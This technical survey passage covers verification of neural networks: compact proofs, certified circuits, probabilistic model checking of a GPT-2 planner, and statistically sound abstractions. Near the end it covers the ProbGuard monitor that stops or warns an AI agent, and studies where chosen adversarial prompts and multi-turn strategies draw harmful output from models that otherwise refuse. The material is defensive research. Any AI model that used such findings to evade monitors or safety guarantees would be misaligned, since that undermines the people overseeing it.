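Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values it still has to take from the network case by case. This count falls from about a billion for the longest proof to about 16,000 for the one with three different numbers, and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shortest. So shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network.

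Some short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number being read. For proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for networks that fit this explanation more closely. In the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

The method fails when small unexplained errors add up. Twenty errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.45, but a worst-case proof must allow for 2. In these networks, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole product with a simple approximation causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became useless.

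They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability alone won't solve the problem, because the cancellation follows no rule that we could use in a proof.

### Later work on compact proofs

These first networks had only attention layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that also contain a layer of ReLU-like neurons. It interprets the neurons as rectangles whose areas add up to an approximate integral. It aims to bound the layer directly from its weights, with computation that grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than with their product.

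Compact proofs can also help judge between competing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that published convincing but incompatible accounts of how networks learn the same algebraic task. A team led by Wilson Wu later found that a more detailed account gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising, although Jaburi had also worked on Wu's proofs.

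People wrote each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to derive such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one shared list of features. Each layer can amplify the previous layer's error and adds its own, as in a chain of autoencoders. Some of the added error arises because several features act on the same neuron, so their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

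A training penalty on such overlaps raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds are useful for single layers of neurons in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but for the whole model they are still vacuous, meaning they would be true of any model.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds a related error in larger models. It constructs a region containing the activations a sentence produces when words are replaced with synonyms, then certifies how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real vector anywhere in that region. Near the start of GPT-2, the error in each activation was typically below 1, about as much as synonym replacement can change the activations. The error grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there,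 so loose bounds were not the only cause of the growth.

Retraining the autoencoder of one middle layer with the verifier's bounds in its training objective cut the certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest for every vector in the region. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of sentences when a single word was replaced with a synonym. The regions enclose recorded activations but not everything that synonyms could produce. Chaining the layers into a proof about the whole model would require a region about five times larger at that middle layer.

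### What a safety case could cite

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table compares what each kind of proof could contribute to one.

| | Hadad and colleagues | Somani | Gross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | A circuit compared with its unmodified network | A circuit in a rebuilt model | The accuracy of an unmodified network |
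| Domain | Small changes to three chosen images | 1,280 listed prompts | All 16.8 million possible sequences |
| Network | At most 72 filters or neurons considered | About the size of GPT-2, with three connections proved | One attention layer |
| Cost | 3 to 50 minutes per circuit for input robustness | 67 seconds, after retraining and replacing parts of the model | 2 million to 140 trillion operations, after people devise the proof |
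| Claim to cite | "Near these images, the circuit's score stays within 2 points of the network's" | "On these prompts, this circuit chooses the right quotation mark" | "The network is right on at least 95% of sequences" |

Only the accuracy bound is directly about what a whole network does. A certified circuit can support such a claim indirectly. If the circuit's score for the correct class is at least 5 throughout a region, and is always within 2 points of the network's score, then the network's score for that class is at least 3 there. But a verifier that can handle the network and the circuit together can usually check the network's score directly, so the circuit is mainly useful for showing which components are enough to produce the score.

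Somani's proof suits a developer willing to design a model around the parts that need checking. It would be most useful for a behavior with a short, complete list of relevant inputs, such as a fixed set of commands to a machine, rather than for open-ended conversation, where no such list exists.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuits and compact proofs still work only on small models, because the proof techniques are hard to scale. A developer can't yet cite any of these proofs for a claim about a current language model as a whole. They could cite one for a small classifier or controller that guards the model, provided the proof covers every input the guard can receive.

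## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A developer who can't prove that a system never misbehaves may still be able to bound how often it does. Such a guarantee can contain two different probabilities. In the claim "we are 95% confident that this robot collides on at most 1% of its runs", the 1% is the limit on how often the robot collides, and the 95% is how confident the developer is, given the evidence, that their abstraction of the robot is right.

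If the abstraction is right, 1,000 runs will have at most ten collisions on average. If it is wrong, it is wrong for all 1,000 runs, and the claim puts no limit on the number of collisions. More data can raise the confidence without making the robot safer.

### A chain of partial texts

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) computes the first kind of probability without needing the second. Its main example is a small GPT-2 model, with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans how to manufacture a part. The model reads six features of the part, such as its geometry and tolerance, and writes a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. There are 7,840 possible parts.

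The researchers represent the model as a Markov chain over partial texts, which avoids the memory problem of chains over clustered hidden states. They build a chain for each part as follows:

1. They compute the probability of every possible next token.
2. Each token with a probability of at least 0.5% leads to a new state. The remaining probability goes to a *sink*, a state that the chain never leaves, labeled "low probability". Paths whose total probability falls below 0.01% also end there.
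3. Partial plans that break the required format go to a sink labeled "invalid". Plans that are still unfinished at the depth limit of 20 go to one labeled "truncated".
4. Finished plans count as successes.

Let φ be a property that only finished plans can have, such as having the operations in the right order. P_M(φ) is the chance that the model writes a plan with this property, and P_D(φ) is the chance that the chain reaches one. Spieker and colleagues prove that

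P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(truncated)

The lower bound holds because every finished path in the chain is a real plan with its original probability. The upper bound holds because the only plans missing from the chain are those it diverted into a sink, and the bound counts all of them as having the property, which is the worst case. If no continuation can repair an invalid plan, the invalid term drops out of the upper bound.

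Suppose the chain gives 0.88 for success, 0.09 for low probability, 0.02 for invalid and 0.01 for truncated. The general upper bound on success is 1, but if invalid plans can't recover, it falls to 0.88 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.98. The model then finishes a valid plan between 88% and 98% of the time. This interval needs no confidence level because it is calculated from the model's token probabilities, not estimated from a sample. It applies only to one part and one way of choosing tokens.

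### What test accuracy hid

Spieker and colleagues examined eight versions of the planner, trained on 1% to 70% of the data. They built a chain for every test part, 37,554 in all, and checked each with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The table shows six of the versions. Test accuracy is measured with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, while the other columns describe sampling from the model's probabilities.

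| Data used for training | Test accuracy | Average probability of success | Average low probability | Test parts with at least 90% guaranteed for the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 62.9% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100% |

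With 15% of the data, the planner had perfect test accuracy but put 9.3% of its probability on plans that greedy decoding never selects. A model reaches that total if it gives 0.65% of its probability to unlikely tokens at each of 15 steps.

The chain doesn't show whether these hidden plans are good or bad. Spieker and colleagues describe what remains in the best-trained version as valid alternatives, but their theorem doesn't establish whether this is true.

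To narrow the intervals, each round of an adapted version of the general refinement loop reopens the five pruned branches that carry the most probability. After five rounds on 50 parts per version, the median low probability fell from 9.0% to 6.7% for the version trained on 15% of the data, and from 4.8% to 3.5% for the one trained on 30%. For the version trained on 1%, it fell only from 92.9% to 91.9%, because so much of the probability is spread over individually unlikely plans.

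In the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, none of the plans in the chains had its operations in the wrong order. The researchers warn that this does not prove that the model never makes the mistake, since a misordered plan could be among the pruned ones. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the upper bound on the chance of a misordered plan is 2.6% on average.

A result above zero proves that a violation can happen. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the chain for one part contains a plan that starts with grinding, a finishing step, before any operation has shaped the part. The model generates this plan with a probability of 0.35%.

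The guarantees also depend on the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, at least 97% of test parts met the 90% standard for the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data. At 1.3, the share dropped sharply.

Larger models lose more probability to the sinks. Spieker and colleagues tested an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas. The test took about nine minutes per prompt. For the 90 prompts where the chain contained at least one valid molecule, on average only 24.8% of the probability ended in a finished formula and 8.4% in a valid one.

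An earlier study, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), applied a similar method to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Exploring five tokens of Mistral-7B's output after "The player won because" took about 13 hours. Each step kept the most likely tokens until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. Keeping 80% at each of five steps retains only 33% of the total probability, so the reported 3.65% chance of a male-leaning text is a lower bound. Replacing "player" with a synonym such as "athlete" or "jock" could change the results considerably, so a guarantee for one prompt doesn't carry over to a paraphrase.

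### What would change with hidden states

All these states are pieces of output, so the resulting claims are about what a model writes, not what its activations represent. A cluster of hidden states would be harder to handle because it merges many states that may have different probabilities for the next step.

Suppose one state in a cluster leads to an unsafe cluster 1% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. A sound abstraction must allow every value from 1% to 20%, and the model checker must use the worst case at each step. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) states the general condition that each abstract state needs a set of probability distributions that includes the true one for every concrete state in its cell.

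In the one-neuron network, every state in M either always or never moves to U in one step, so the sound range for that transition is 0 to 100%. This range gives no more information than the existential transition did. The 2.8% obtained by counting was an average over recorded runs and would not be sound here.

Giving each transition its own probability range can also lose information. Suppose a system goes left or right with equal probability. Left leads to cell 1 or 2 and right leads to cell 3 or 4, depending on the concrete state. The probability of reaching each cell then ranges from 0 to 50%. Taken separately, these ranges allow 50% for cell 3 and 50% for cell 4, as if the system always went right. If cells 3 and 4 are unsafe, the computed risk is 100%, but the true risk is 50%.

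Gracia and Lahijanian show that a common way of computing such ranges may not approach the true probability, even as the cells become arbitrarily small. The bounds do converge if the abstraction also records facts such as that cells 1 and 2 have a combined probability of exactly 50%. Their proof assumes the system's equations are known and covers a limited number of steps. For a language model, an analyst would first have to bound the network's behavior over whole clusters, which is not yet possible.

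### Estimating transitions from data

When the transition probabilities can't be computed, researchers can estimate them from samples, which introduces the second kind of probability. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this for systems that steer by camera in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They assume that the controller and the laws of motion are known but the errors of the neural network that reads the images are not.

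They divide the possible positions into tiles and collect the network's estimates in each tile. They then use the counts to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate. This interval extends the binomial bound for test runs without failures to samples that include failures. For example, if an error occurs in 10 of 200 samples, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

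These intervals become the transition probabilities of an *interval Markov decision process*, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A model checker then finds the least favorable values within the ranges. If the result is a success rate of at least 1 − β, the guarantee is

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (success) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is about the system's behavior, and the outer one is about the data. The guarantee holds because, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real system is one of those the model allows and so does at least as well as the worst of them. The intervals miss the true probabilities for at most a fraction δ of possible datasets. Peper and colleagues call an abstraction with this property *statistically sound*.

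In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a wall. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and δ set to 5%, model checking gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 69% from the starting corner. The guarantee was very cautious, since the agent succeeded in all four sets of 1,000 runs under the same conditions. Requiring more confidence widens the intervals and lowers the guaranteed success rate.

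In a second test, a car had to climb a hill using position estimates from noisy images. The guarantee was 99.91%, but the reported starting points were already close to the goal, with the car moving at or near its top speed.

The published algorithm for the intervals has two gaps. First, it limits the chance of error to 5% for each tile separately, so up to 29 of the 576 tiles could have a wrong interval on average. To be 95% confident about all the tiles at once, an analyst would also have to divide the 5% by 576. Second, it computes intervals only for estimates that appear in a tile's data, but an estimate that never appears in 200 samples could still have a probability of up to 1.8%.

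### Learned chains for agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned chain to warn that an AI agent is heading toward an unsafe state. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and the answers form the abstract state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs, then adds one to the count for each transition the expert has not ruled out. This avoids treating a transition as impossible just because it was not observed, but adding one is a convention and does not bound the transition's true probability.

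While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. For rules with a deadline, such as stopping soon after a light turns yellow, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state so that the chain tracks how much time is left.

The researchers tested a household agent based on GPT-4o mini (2024) in simulation. The monitor could stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

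| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a violation. With a threshold of 30%, it warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, so some were too late to help. A threshold of 50% gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but flagged 75% of the safe drives, and a threshold of 70% flagged all of them.

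These thresholds concern only the first kind of probability. The researchers calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for the household agent to be 95% confident that a chain's safety estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. They used 30 runs per scenario or task and say they did not aim to certify the chains.

The driving figure is also for a weaker guarantee, because the stronger one used for the household agent would require an impractical number of runs. The car stays in the same abstract state for long periods, so its risk depends on very rare transitions. Suppose that at each step it has a 0.001% chance of crashing, a 0.001% chance of arriving, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of eventually crashing is then 50%. If the chance of crashing at each step is estimated as 0.002% instead, the predicted risk rises to 67%.

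Even with enough runs, the guarantee would be incomplete. The researchers point out that it covers errors from limited data, but not errors that arise when the abstraction omits something important or when the next step depends on more than the current label. The one-neuron chain had the second problem, since its risk estimate did not rise with the true risk.

ProbGuard learns its chain from recorded runs and does not update it during use. Its warnings can therefore create another mismatch, because an agent that has just received a warning may behave differently from the agent in those recordings.

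### When conditions change

All these estimates assume that the system in use behaves like the system in the data. Peper and colleagues test this assumption by collecting data in the new conditions. For each tile, they start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, update this belief with the new data, and calculate the probability that the true rates lie inside the old intervals. They report the median of these probabilities over all tiles.

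In the waypoint test, this confidence was 65% to 78% when conditions had not changed. When the researchers shifted the position estimates by 2.45 units or more, the confidence fell to zero. The agent then succeeded in at most 50.5% of runs, below the 58% that the model checker had guaranteed for the original conditions. The method therefore correctly detected large changes. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether the guarantee still held, though developers would probably need the most help with those shifts.

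The median can also hide local failures, since almost half the tiles could have a confidence near zero without affecting it. Peper and colleagues chose it because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But their theorem covers only their most conservative method, so a developer who wants the formal guarantee can't substitute the median.

A new controller can change the conditions even if the environment stays the same, because it may take the system to different states. Suppose a camera system makes errors 1% of the time in daylight and 20% of the time at dusk. Its average error rate is 2.9% under a controller that drives at dusk 10% of the time, and 10.5% under one that drives at dusk half the time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by putting separate intervals on the error rates in each state, which don't depend on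 how often the system visits that state. The intervals would still become invalid if a dirty lens changed those rates.

### Users who search for failures

A low average failure rate in ordinary use gives little protection against people who choose inputs to cause a failure. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) studied four language models that refused every harmful request under greedy decoding. The average probability of a harmful continuation was 0.2% to 21.1% on the original requests, but 14.4% to 90.7% on prompts selected to find failures.

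Such users can also try repeatedly. If a model misbehaves 0.2% of the time on some prompt, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is about 86%.

If the domain is small enough, a developer can compute an interval for every input and report the worst one, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on typical use. This would be feasible for the manufacturing planner, which has only 7,840 possible parts. No user could then find a part with a worse guarantee than the reported one, though repeated attempts would still raise the chance of seeing a failure.

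Free text doesn't allow this, but a developer can at least write down which users the claim covers. *Lumos* (2025) certifies language models against such specifications. One of them describes a conversation with three harmful questions, where each question after the first depends on whether the model complied with the previous one. All three replies must be safe. The claim covers users who adapt in this way, but not those who use a different strategy.

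Longer conversations weaken the guarantee further. If each reply is safe with a probability of at least 99% whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 replies is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve this guarantee by grouping conversations into a few modes according to numerical representations of their text. It bounds the chance of staying safe within each mode and when moving between modes. In experiments on six language models, the observed safety was higher than the certified bounds.
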